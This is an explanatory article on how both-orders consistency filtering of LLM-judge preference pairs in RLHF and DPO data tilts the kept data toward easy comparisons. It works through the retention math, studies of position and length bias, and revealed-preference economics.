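# How consistency filtering tilts preference data toward easy comparisons

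## Preference pairs, reward models and the consistency filter

Consistency filtering cleans the comparison data that developers use to train AI systems. Each item in the data is a judgement that one answer is better than another. The developer obtains each judgement at least twice, changing something that should not matter, usually which answer comes first, and keeps it only if the verdict stays the same. This removes unreliable judgements without human checking. It may also change which kinds of comparison remain, and therefore what a model trained on them learns about close calls.

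The filter comes near the start of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects preferences and fits a reward model to them, and finally adjusts the language model so that its answers score well under the reward model.

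In one of Lambert's examples, a user asks how to sleep better. Answer A is a single sentence that recommends a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark, quiet bedroom. Answer B is a page of headed lists that gives much of the same advice and adds a fixed wake time, morning light and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists.

### From a label to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better answer. The label may come from a person or from an LLM judge, a language model that receives the prompt with both answers and returns a verdict. The margin of a pair is the difference in quality between the two answers, as the judge perceives it. The sleep answers are probably a close pair, meaning one with a margin near zero, because B is fuller, A takes five seconds to read, and reasonable people would disagree about which is better.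 If A were replaced with an answer that recommends espresso at bedtime, the margin would be large, making it an easy pair. The label records which answer won but not by how much, so it doesn't distinguish close pairs from easy ones.

A reward model turns such labels into scores. It is usually a copy of the instruction-following model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score *r*, for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, connects the scores to the labels:

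$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the judge prefers A to B, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The log-odds of preferring A equal the score of A minus the score of B, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the prediction.

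To fit the scores, the developer minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs in the data:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is 0.69 when the model scores both answers equally, 0.05 when it scores the chosen answer three points higher, and 3.05 when it scores the chosen answer three points lower. Each label records only which answer was chosen, so the model can learn the size of a gap only from how often judges choose the same kind of answer in similar pairs. If judges see many pairs like the sleep pair and pick the longer answer 73 times in 100, the average loss on those pairs is lowest when the model scores the longer answer one point higher.

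Calibration is the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies. If a reward model is well calibrated, then among the pairs where it gives one answer a 0.73 probability of being preferred, the judge prefers that answer about 73% of the time. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a reward model can rank the right answer higher in every close pair and still be badly calibrated if it assigns a probability of 0.95 where 0.60 would be correct.

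In the last step the developer trains the policy, the language model that will answer users. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

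Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer from the policy π, and the second term is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, π-ref. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy's answers similar to those in the reward model's training data, because the reward model is accurate only on such answers.

The same paper introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the known solution of the objective above, in which the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(*r*/β) and rescales. Solving for the reward gives β log(π/π-ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The result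 is the reward-model loss with β log(π/π-ref) in place of each score. Filtering still affects DPO, since the policy learns directly from the pairs that pass the filter.

### Labelling in both orders

A frame is any feature of how a comparison is presented, such as the order of the answers or the wording of the judge's instructions, that should not affect which answer is better. A flip is a change of label when only the frame changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often swapping the order of the answers causes a flip. GPT-3.5 answered each question twice, and three LLM judges compared the two answers in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The test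 was deliberately hard, with answers that people could not always tell apart, so those judges would probably flip less often on ordinary data.

Those judges are long obsolete, but newer ones still show order effects. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the second answer more than 60% of the time, although the order was random. Some specialised reward models that compare two answers at once are far more sensitive to order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that one of them, RRM-7B, scored 75.8 or 29.6 on the same instruction-following benchmark depending on the order of the answers. Human annotators can be inconsistent too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) documents 44 cases in which the same annotator rated the same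 answer to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. These cases were found by searching for them, so the count doesn't show how common they are.

This instability is the reason for filtering. If a judge picks whichever sleep answer comes second, the label depends on how the developer's code happened to arrange the pair, and it carries almost no information about the answers. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) calls the result a spurious reward signal. The usual consistency filter works as follows:

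1. Show the judge the prompt with A first and B second, and record the verdict.
2. Show the judge the same prompt with B first and A second, and record the verdict again.
3. Translate both verdicts from positions into answers, so that "the second one" means B in step 1 and A in step 2.
4. If both verdicts name the same answer, keep the pair with that label. If they differ, discard the pair.

The procedure doubles the number of calls to the judge, and it catches only errors that depend on the order of the answers. A judge that consistently favors long answers will choose B for the sleep question in both orders, whether or not B is better, and the pair will pass. Zheng and colleagues found this bias when they padded 23 answers with reworded copies of their own lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases. Passing the filter is therefore much stronger evidence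 that the order did not decide the label than that the label is right.

### Variants of the rule

The both-orders test predates its use as a filter on the data described below. Zheng and colleagues adopted it for MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for comparing chatbots. A chatbot wins a comparison only if the judge prefers its answer in both orders, and a flip counts as a tie. This suited their aim of scoring chatbots, since a tie is a valid score. Some builders of training data apply the same test but discard the pairs that flip. Recording those flips as ties instead is one of the remedies for the losses that filtering causes. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which uses a judge to choose among candidate solutions after training, picks the winner at random when the two orders disagree.

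A developer can also make the test stricter by adding frames. *Joint Consistency* (2026) showed a judge the same 7,840 pairs of worked solutions in both orders under three different prompts, which makes six frames per pair. It used the frames to measure sensitivity rather than to discard pairs, but a filter could require agreement across all six. Each added frame gives a pair another chance to fail, so adding frames can never increase the number of pairs kept.

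Other pipelines require agreement between judges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) filters a very large pool of existing preference pairs. It keeps a pair if the original label matches the verdict of a reward model trained on human-verified data and also matches either a group of LLM judges or the best reward model so far. About 5 million pairs passed. On a smaller scale, *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) drops a pair of summaries when its automatic measures of factual accuracy disagree, which happened for 27% to 37% of pairs, depending on the model and the data set. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of a group of LLM judges had an average correlation of 0.174, compared with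 zero for independent judges.

A consistency filter can also remove individual criteria while keeping the pair in the data. *CriterAlign* (2026), a method for judging computer code, has the judge compare two programs on several criteria, removes the criteria whose verdict changes when the programs swap order, and decides the comparison on the rest. Before filtering, the first program won 44.4% of the criterion verdicts and the second won 31.5%. After filtering, the shares were 40.3% and 42.0%.

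### A current pipeline

Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, applied the plain version of the filter to music. They collected clips from 23 music generators and paired clips made from the same prompt, which could combine a text description, lyrics and a reference recording. Qwen3-Omni, a language model that accepts audio, judged each pair in both orders. Each time, it gave one label for musicality (which clip is better as music) and one for alignment (which clip follows the prompt more closely).

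| Stage | Number | Share of sampled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs sampled | 129,545 | 100% |
| Musicality labels that agreed in both orders | 114,694 | 88.5% |
| Alignment labels that agreed in both orders | 117,828 | 91.0% |
| Pairs that agreed on both questions | about 110,000 | about 85% |

On musicality, the clip called A won 51.96% of comparisons when it came first and 59.27% when it came second, so Qwen3-Omni tended to pick the later clip. Some pairs probably also failed the filter because of run-to-run noise. On a separate set of 500 pairs, two runs of Qwen3-Omni gave the same musicality label 94.4% of the time and the same alignment label 94.1%, so simply repeating a question changed about 6% of labels.

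Ties also affect how to read the table. A pair that the judge calls a tie in both orders counts as agreement and passes the filter. Ties make up 22.7% of the surviving alignment labels, but Ma and colleagues leave them out when they train the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Losing some 19,500 doubtful pairs looks harmless if they resemble the rest, because reward models trained on far fewer pairs did no worse. Ma and colleagues trained reward models on subsets of the filtered data and then fine-tuned them on human labels. Final accuracy was 77.8% on musicality and 74.0% on alignment with 64,000 pairs, compared with 76.1% and 73.5% with all 110,000.

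There are early signs that some pairs are more prone to flip than others. The counts in the table imply that about 7,000 pairs failed on both musicality and alignment, whereas independent failures would have produced about 1,300. Part of that overlap must come from the judge's tendency to give both questions the same answer, but some overlap would also occur if certain pairs were prone to flip. *MetaCurate* (2026), which ranks recorded attempts at coding tasks, reports that swapping the order often changes the verdict when two attempts are close in rank. If the retention rate, the probability that a pair of a given margin passes the filter, differs between close and easy pairs, then the discarded pairs are not a random sample of the data.

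## Why agreement across framings favours large differences

A simple model of the judge is enough to work out the retention rate. Let *m* be the margin of a pair, positive if the judge perceives A as the better answer, and let *b* be the pull of position in the same units. If *b* = 1, coming first is worth as much to an answer as one extra point of score. The judge then prefers A with probability σ(*m* + *b*) when A comes first and σ(*m* − *b*) when A comes second, where σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The filter keeps the pair if both verdicts name A or both name B:

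$$R(m) = \sigma(m+b)\,\sigma(m-b) + \left[1-\sigma(m+b)\right]\left[1-\sigma(m-b)\right]$$

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the outcomes in the two orders are independent for a given *m* and *b*.

Suppose *b* = 1 and the two answers are equally good. The judge picks A 73% of the time when A comes first and 27% of the time when A comes second. It picks A in both orders with probability 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.197, and B in both orders with the same probability, so the filter keeps the pair 39% of the time. At a margin of 3, the judge picks A 98% of the time in one order and 88% in the other, and the filter keeps the pair 87% of the time. The table starts with 1,000 pairs at each of four margins, so each margin begins with a 25% share.

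| Margin | Retention rate, *b* = 1 | Pairs kept out of 1,000 | Share of kept pairs | Retention rate, *b* = 0 | Share of kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 393 | 16% | 0.50 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 500 | 20% | 0.61 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 709 | 29% | 0.79 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 867 | 35% | 0.91 | 32% |

Removing position bias from the judge would not remove the skew. The last two columns describe a judge with no position bias, and the skew is nearly as large. Such a judge is still somewhat random, so when it is asked twice about a close pair, its answers match only about half the time.

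### Noise and position pull

The formula simplifies to

$$R(m) = \frac{\cosh m}{\cosh m + \cosh b}, \qquad \cosh x = \frac{e^{x} + e^{-x}}{2}$$

The odds of keeping a comparison are cosh *m* divided by cosh *b*, where *m* is the margin and *b* is the position pull. Because cosh is smallest at zero and rises equally on both sides, the probability of keeping a comparison increases with the size of the margin, whichever answer is better. This probability is exactly one half when the margin and the position pull are equal in size. For any value of *b*, the odds are about ten times higher at a margin of 3 than at a margin of 0.

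A stronger pull makes the tilt worse because it reduces retention by a larger proportion when the margin is small. With no pull, a pair at margin 3 is 1.8 times as likely to be kept as a pair at margin 0. The ratio rises to 2.2 at *b* = 1 and 5.5 at *b* = 3. Adding frames has a similar effect. If a judge without position bias has to give the same verdict six times, retention falls to 3% at margin 0 and 75% at margin 3, and pairs at margin 0 make up 2% of the pairs kept.

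A judge without randomness picks A whenever *m* + *b* is positive in one order and whenever *m* − *b* is positive in the other, so its two verdicts agree only if the absolute margin is larger than the pull *b*. The filter keeps every pair above that threshold and discards every pair below it, which leaves a gap in the data around a margin of zero instead of gradually thinning out close pairs. If *b* is zero, the judge never flips and the filter removes nothing.

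A real judge's pull varies, and may be strong for essays and weak for code. Averaging the formula over different values of *b* still gives a retention rate that rises with the margin, as long as the pull is not systematically stronger on easy pairs. Failures unrelated to the answers, such as a verdict that the developer's code can't read, would remove the same share of pairs at every margin and leave the skew unchanged. Letting judges declare ties raises retention at margins near zero, but the tied pairs drop out before Bradley-Terry training, as they did in the music data.

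### Flips and the quality gap in practice

Early evidence that LLM judges' flips concentrate on close pairs comes from *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 compared answers from Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot, with answers from two rivals on 80 questions. Swapping the order of the answers changed the result on 37 questions (46.3%) when the rival was ChatGPT, but on only 4 (5.0%) when it was Alpaca-13B, a much weaker model that lost to Vicuna 92.5% of the time in either position. A consistency filter would keep 43 of the ChatGPT comparisons and 76 of the Alpaca ones, reducing the closer contest from 50% of the pooled data to 36%.

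ChatGPT was a far more biased judge on the same questions, with conflict rates of 82.5% in the closer contest and 52.5% in the other. The same filter would leave 14 and 38 comparisons, so the closer contest would make up 27% of the data. The formula predicts this for a stronger position pull, though two judges and three chatbots are limited evidence.

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of the question. It collected more than 150,000 judgements from 15 LLM judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software-design tasks. Each candidate model faced a fixed opponent, Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench and a human's work on DevBench. The judges saw each pair in both orders.

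Shi and colleagues derived the quality gap from the verdicts themselves. A candidate earns one point for each comparison that it wins in both orders and half a point for each tie or flip. Its total divided by the number of comparisons is its overall win rate, and the quality gap is the distance of that rate from one half:

$$\delta = \left| \frac{C_w + \tfrac{1}{2}(C_t + C_I)}{n} - \frac{1}{2} \right|$$

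*C*-w counts consistent wins, *C*-t consistent ties and *C*-I inconsistent pairs of verdicts, out of *n* comparisons. The gap ranges from 0 to 0.5 and describes a candidate's record over a set of questions, not the margin of a single pair.

Shi and colleagues plotted consistency against the overall win rate, and the points followed a rough parabola, lowest near a win rate of one half and rising towards 0 and 1. On MT-Bench, the same shape appeared for each judge. They add that exceptions are common, and individual points lie well away from the curve.

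This shape is partly a result of arithmetic. Flips count as half-points and pull the win rate towards one half, so large gaps require high consistency. A gap of 0.4, for example, is possible only if at least 80% of the verdicts were consistent. Small gaps don't require low consistency, since a candidate that wins half its comparisons in both orders and loses the other half in both orders has a gap of zero and no flips. The drop in consistency at gaps near zero is therefore an empirical finding.

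They used regressions to predict consistency from the quality gap, the judge, the candidate, the type of task and the lengths of the texts, then removed one factor at a time. On MT-Bench, removing the quality gap increased the unexplained variation by 25%, about as much as removing the judge. On DevBench, removing the gap increased it by 24%, compared with 153% for removing the judge. The length of the answers made almost no difference to consistency on either benchmark.

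The same study helps separate noise from position pull. Most capable judges gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time when shown an identical prompt again. GPT-4o was almost perfectly repeatable on MT-Bench, but only 76% of its verdicts stayed the same when the order of the answers changed. It is therefore close to the case without randomness, in which the filter removes nearly all pairs whose difference falls inside a band around zero and few outside it.

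### Gaps measured by people

Measuring the gap independently of the judge avoids the circularity. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, used two collections of texts that people had already rated. CLEAR contains reading passages that teachers had compared in pairs for how easily students would understand them, and ASAP 2.0 contains student essays marked from 1 to 6. Six small LLM judges compared 200 texts from each collection in both orders.

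In all twelve combinations of judge and collection, verdicts were more consistent in the quarter of pairs with the widest human gap than in the quarter with the narrowest. The table gives the results for CLEAR. The last two columns, calculated from the others, show how much of the data each quarter would supply if a developer applied a consistency filter to the judge's verdicts. Before filtering, each quarter supplies 25%.

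| Judge | Consistent, all pairs | Consistent, closest quarter | Consistent, widest quarter | Closest quarter's share after filtering | Widest quarter's share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 21% | 30% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 22% | 29% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 22% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 10% | 52% |
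| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 19% | 32% |

The tilt is modest for five of the six judges. The closest pairs' share of the data falls by two to six percentage points, less than in the worked example with *b* = 1. The exception is Gemma-3-4B, which picked the first text in almost every inconsistent case. Filtering on its verdicts would discard 78% of the data, and more than half of the remaining pairs would come from the quarter with the widest differences.

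These figures come from educational texts and may differ for chatbot answers. Brocai and Becker chose such texts because they needed a reliable rating for each one, which ordinary preference data lack. A similar pattern appears in judgements of search results. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), LLM judges compared passages that already had relevance grades, and a flip counted as a tie. Ties were more common between top-graded and acceptable passages than between top-graded and unacceptable ones.

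Brocai and Becker also give a reason not to treat every flip as an error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both outcomes of a close comparison are almost equally likely, so a change of verdict is expected noise. When the gap is wide, one outcome is much more likely, so a flip is good evidence that the judge made an error. A consistency filter removes both kinds of flip, and most of those it removes probably reflect ordinary uncertainty about close pairs.

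### Weaker and less direct evidence

In one large data set, consistency rose only slightly with the size of the difference. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, gave an LLM pairs of conference papers and 20 hypotheses about why one might be stronger, for example that the other paper had little connection with neighbouring fields. For 5,000 pairs, they calculated the share of the 20 verdicts that stayed the same when the papers swapped places, and regressed it on the difference in the papers' human review scores. The coefficient was 0.01, so each extra point of difference went with about one percentage point more consistency. This was highly significant because the sample was large, but the score difference explained only 1.5% of the variation in consistency.

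The selection of pairs partly explains this. Bao and colleagues used only papers whose scores differed by more than one standard deviation within their conference, partly to limit position bias. This excluded the close pairs, where the formula predicts most of the flips. Selection can't be the whole explanation, though, because average consistency was only 77%, which means many of the remaining comparisons were still hard for the judge. A review score reflects a paper's overall quality, while each verdict concerned one narrow aspect of it. Two papers with very different scores may be nearly equal in how well they connect with other fields. Retention depends on the margin the judge perceives, and a poor proxy for that margin will make the curve look flat.

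Filtering human preferences by number of votes had an effect similar to what the formula predicts. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024) describes a model that writes memory aids for vocabulary. Students voted on pairs of aids, and the researchers calculated a second label from the votes, ratings and how quickly students learned the word. They dropped pairs on which two or fewer students had picked a winner. On the remaining pairs, the vote and the combined label almost always chose the same aid, which left too few disagreements to study. After the researchers put back the pairs with exactly two votes, the labels disagreed on 20%.

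Their explanation is that the filter had removed noise and left clear preferences. That fits the argument here, but the rule counted votes and did not test whether a label stayed the same when the framing changed. The researchers had also added random variation to the combined label for this comparison to increase disagreement, so the restored pairs do not account for the full 20%.

The close pairs in the same study may have been worth including. One version of the model was trained with DPO on 348 pairs that had a clear winner by vote. Another version also trained on 117 tied pairs and 12 pairs without votes, using the combined label to pick the winner. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the second version's memory aids won for 28% of words, the first version's won for 18%, and the rest were ties. Since the second version had 37% more data, the gain may have come as much from the amount of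 data as from the kind of pair.

No published study appears to have compared the margins in one pool of preference pairs before and after a both-orders filter. *CriterAlign* comes closest, comparing its verdicts on individual criteria before and after filtering. It reports that the filter removed 25,464 of 75,177 verdicts, or about 34%, but its figure of 55,511 remaining verdicts implies a loss of 26%. It measured how evenly the verdicts were split between the first and second program, not how far apart the programs were in quality.

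The overall retention rate is a poor substitute for that measurement, because even a high rate doesn't reveal whether the mix of close and easy pairs has changed. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large evaluation of chatbot answers in several languages, both the human evaluators and the LLM evaluator kept their verdict more than 90% of the time when the options swapped places. A filter on such data would remove at most a tenth of the pairs. But if close pairs made up a quarter of the pool and the filter removed 10% of the pool, all of them close pairs, their share would fall from 25% to 17%. That is almost as low as in the worked example, where the filter discards 38% of the data.

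### Consistent but mistaken labels

As the sleep question showed, labels that depend on length pass the filter whether or not they are right. In the formula, this length bias is part of the margin.

*OffsetBias* (2024) found that length began to influence the LLM judges it tested when the bad answer was more than twice as long as the good one. The two answers to the sleep question, a sentence and a page, differ in length by much more than that. Suppose the sentence is actually better by one point, but a judge gives the page three extra points for its length. The judge then favours the page by two points. With *b* = 1, the filter keeps 71% of such pairs, and nearly all of the kept labels are wrong.

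Now suppose the sentence is better by three points. Its quality exactly offsets the bonus for length, so the perceived margin is zero and the filter keeps only 39% of the pairs. The retention rate has fallen even though the true difference has grown. The filter therefore discards the largest share of pairs when the difference in quality cancels out the judge's bias, and these pairs could have taught a reward model that longer is not always better.

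Such errors are easy to detect in mathematics, because each answer is either right or wrong. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, gave LLM judges pairs of worked solutions in both orders and averaged the results. When only one solution was correct, the judges did well if it came from the model that was better at mathematics overall. If it came from the weaker model, their accuracy was often below 20%. Position bias can't explain this, because a judge that always chose the first solution would have scored 50%. An average below 20% means the judge was wrong in both orders on at least 60% of those pairs. In some of these errors, the judge called both solutions right or both wrong, which would give no preference label. The others would pass a consistency filter with the wrong solution marked as better.

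Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write in a more convincing style. They could predict 70% to 75% of the judges' verdicts from simple features of the language, without checking the reasoning. Swapping the order of two solutions doesn't change their style, so a judge that relies on style will give consistent verdicts, which pass the filter.

A judge can also find a difference where there is little or none. In *PARIKSHA*, when human annotators had marked both answers in a pair as containing hallucinations, the LLM evaluator still chose a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. Its choices rarely changed when the order of the answers was switched, so most of them would probably survive filtering.

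The judge's confidence doesn't identify these cases either. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* reports confidence only for comparisons that did not end in a tie. On one set of search queries, the Gemma judge's average confidence was 0.979 when it picked the more relevant passage and 0.964 when it picked the less relevant one.

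## What the surviving labels say about the discarded ones

A consistency filter discards pairs whose labels flip, but the reward model trained on the remaining pairs still scores every answer, including answers much like those in the discarded pairs. In effect, it applies the pattern in the surviving labels to them. Whether this works depends on how the surviving and discarded pairs differ. Statisticians call this a sample-selection problem, and economists face a version of it when they infer what people want from choices that change with the default option.

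Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a rule for conflicting choices that resembles a consistency filter. Option x ranks above option y if a person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. If the person picks x in one frame and y in another, the rule leaves the two unranked. An analyst may first set aside choices that people made in confusing or manipulative circumstances, but should then accept the ambiguity that remains. Bernheim and Rangel treat choices as a guide to welfare in their own right, so they don't look for a hidden preference behind conflicting ones.

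A reward model can't leave two answers unranked in this way. Even equal scores amount to a prediction that a judge would pick each answer half the time.

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020) works out what the choices of consistent people can reveal about everyone else. It objects to the earlier rule because researchers usually see each person in only one frame, so they can't tell whose choices are consistent. It also objects that the rule gives no information about inconsistent people, whose behaviour depends on the frame a policymaker picks.

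### Consistent choosers and everyone else

Goldin and Reck start from what they call the consistency principle, which is that a person who would choose the same option in every frame prefers that option. The principle fails when a bias operates in every frame. Their example is a person whose impatience leads to the same mistake under both defaults. The counterpart in preference data is a judge that favours long answers whichever order the answers are shown in.

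In their main example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. When customers have to opt in, 40% allow it. When they have to opt out, 65% allow it. Suppose the company assigns customers to a policy at random, and that making an option the default never drives anyone away from it. Then the 40% who accept under opt-in, against the default, would also accept under opt-out. Likewise, the 35% who refuse under opt-out would also refuse under opt-in. The remaining 25% follow the default.

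| | Would refuse under opt-in | Would accept under opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Would refuse under opt-out | 35% | 0% |
| Would accept under opt-out | 25% | 40% |

Consistent customers make up 75% of the total, and 40 out of every 75 of them, or about 53%, prefer to accept. The share in the whole population follows from a formula:

$$P(\text{accept}) = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{consistent}) - \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\text{preference}, \text{consistency})}{P(\text{consistent})}$$

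Here P(accept) is the share of people who prefer to accept, preference is 1 for those people and 0 for the rest, and consistency is 1 for people who ignore the default and 0 for the rest. The covariance is positive if people who prefer to accept are more likely to be consistent than people who prefer to refuse. If the covariance is zero, the 53% figure holds for the whole population.

The company's data don't determine the covariance. If none of the customers who follow the default really want to accept, the covariance is 0.10 and the population share is 40%. If all of them do, the covariance is about −0.09 and the share is 65%. The true share must therefore lie between 40% and 65%, the two observed acceptance rates.

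These bounds depend on the assumption that the default pulls everyone the same way. Without it, some customers might accept only when acceptance is not the default, and the population share could be anything from 5% to 100%. A majority could even choose one option under each default while a majority prefers the other.

### Types of person or size of stakes

The sign of the covariance depends on why some people are consistent. Goldin and Reck describe two models. In the first, sensitivity to the default is a personal trait shaped by things like education or past experience. Consistent people then have different preferences from the rest only if those same factors also affect preferences. For example, if educated customers are both more consistent and more protective of their data, the share who want to accept will be lower in the consistent group than among all customers.

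In the second model, going against the default takes effort, and a person makes that effort only if the benefit of getting the preferred option outweighs it. The consistent people are therefore those who care most about the outcome relative to the effort.

The stakes model predicts the tilt toward easy pairs. For a preference pair, the margin replaces the stakes and the pull of position replaces the effort. The result is the deterministic judge from the previous section, which flips only when the margin falls within a band around zero. The trait model doesn't predict this tilt. If a judge is sensitive to order on essays but not on code, the filter will remove essays, and it could remove close and easy ones at the same rate.

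A tilt toward easy pairs doesn't always change which kind of answer wins. In the stakes model, the covariance is zero if the margins are equally large on both sides. Suppose instead that longer answers win by three points when they are better, while shorter answers win by one. At the earlier table's retention rates for *b* = 1, the filter keeps 87% of the first group and 50% of the second. If the pool contained equal numbers of both, pairs where the longer answer is better would make up 63% of the filtered data.

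### Evidence from pension enrolment

Goldin and Reck applied their method to a large American health care and insurance firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in April 1998. Under the old opt-in policy, 49.1% of new employees joined, compared with 85.9% under the new policy. By the same reasoning as in the privacy example, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol.

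When Goldin and Reck grouped the workforce by pay, age, sex and race, the groups with a higher share of consistent employees also had a stronger preference for enrolment. Employees earning more than $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning less than $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. This suggests that consistency and a preference for enrolment are positively correlated, in which case 77.7% is too high an estimate of the share of the whole workforce that prefers enrolment.

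| Assumption about inconsistent employees | Share of them who prefer enrolment | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| They resemble consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They resemble consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Low stakes explain their inconsistency | 56.1% | 69.2% |
| No assumption about their preferences | 0% to 100% | 49.1% to 85.9% |

The stakes model gives the figure closest to an even split because it treats inconsistent employees as people with little to gain or lose either way. Goldin and Reck present it as an extreme case, in which stakes account for all the variation in consistency that the employees' characteristics don't explain. No one observed the employees' true preferences, so the data can't show which row is right. One reassuring check on the estimates is that preference for enrolment was highest in the groups most likely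 to stay for two years, after which employees could keep the employer's contributions.

### From people to preference pairs

In preference data, the units are pairs of answers instead of people, and the consistent units are the pairs that pass the filter. The question might be how often the judge prefers the longer answer.

A developer who labels every pair in both orders can see which pairs are consistent without assuming the direction of the framing effect. Goldin and Reck point out that seeing the first frame may affect people's second answer, but this problem doesn't arise for an LLM judge that receives each order in a separate call.

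Seeing both frames is valuable because one frame can push different judges in opposite directions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 people rated prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Two of the prompts were differently worded versions of the same question about finding weaknesses in a piece of software. Their average ratings differed by only 1.1 points, but 22.2% of the people who rated both gave them scores more than 30 points apart. Most of these shifts must have cancelled out, so the wording would seem hardly to matter if we looked only at the averages.

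LLM judges also differ from the people in Goldin and Reck's model, who always make the same choice in a given frame. A judge's verdicts are partly random, so even pairs with no margin sometimes pass the filter. Two matching verdicts therefore don't guarantee that the judge had a preference, which makes the consistency principle less reliable for preference pairs.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. It is consistent on 60 and picks the longer answer in 45 of those, so the filtered data show a 75% preference for longer answers. If the true preference in all 40 discarded pairs is for the shorter answer, the longer answer is preferred in 45% of the original 100 pairs. If the true preference in all 40 is for the longer answer, that share is 85%. These cases correspond to covariances of 0.18 and −0.06 in the formula.

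The filtered data may be wrong even about the direction of the preference. A reward model whose only input was which answer is longer would learn from the filtered pairs to score the longer answer 1.1 points higher. The full set is compatible with anything from a 0.2-point penalty to a 1.7-point bonus for the longer answer. Even this range assumes that the 60 surviving labels are correct.

The width of the range always equals the share of pairs discarded, so a filter that discards few pairs can't distort an overall share much. In the music data, 11.5% of musicality labels failed the filter, so the range would be 11.5 percentage points wide for any question of this kind.

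### Narrowing the range

One way to narrow the range is to compare discarded pairs with similar pairs that survived, as Goldin and Reck did with employees of the same pay and age. Suppose that 60 of the 100 prompts ask for advice and 40 ask for an explanation, and that the filter keeps 24 advice pairs and 36 explanation pairs. The labels favour the longer answer in 12 of the surviving advice pairs (50%) and 33 of the surviving explanation pairs (92%). Weighting these percentages by the original mix of prompts gives 67%, compared with 75% across all surviving pairs.

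This correction works if the type of prompt explains why some pairs flip. If pairs of the same type flip because their margins are small, the discarded advice pairs will still differ from the surviving ones. If most flipped pairs have margins near zero, the discarded pairs probably lean each way about equally often. If the 40 flipped pairs split evenly, the overall share would be 65%.

Keeping one randomly chosen verdict for each flipped pair would also give about 65%, but it would do so whatever the judge's real preferences were. Goldin and Reck make a similar point about referendums. If the wording of the question affects some voters, randomising it evenly between two versions pulls the result toward one half, which is accurate only if those voters are evenly divided.

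More information can come from a change that makes people less sensitive to the frame without changing what they want, which Goldin and Reck call a decision quality instrument. Giving people more time to decide might be one. In a hypothetical extension of the privacy example, such a change raises the share of consistent customers from 75% to 95%. Only a quarter of the newly consistent customers prefer to accept, so the share of all consistent customers who prefer to accept drops from 53% to 47%.

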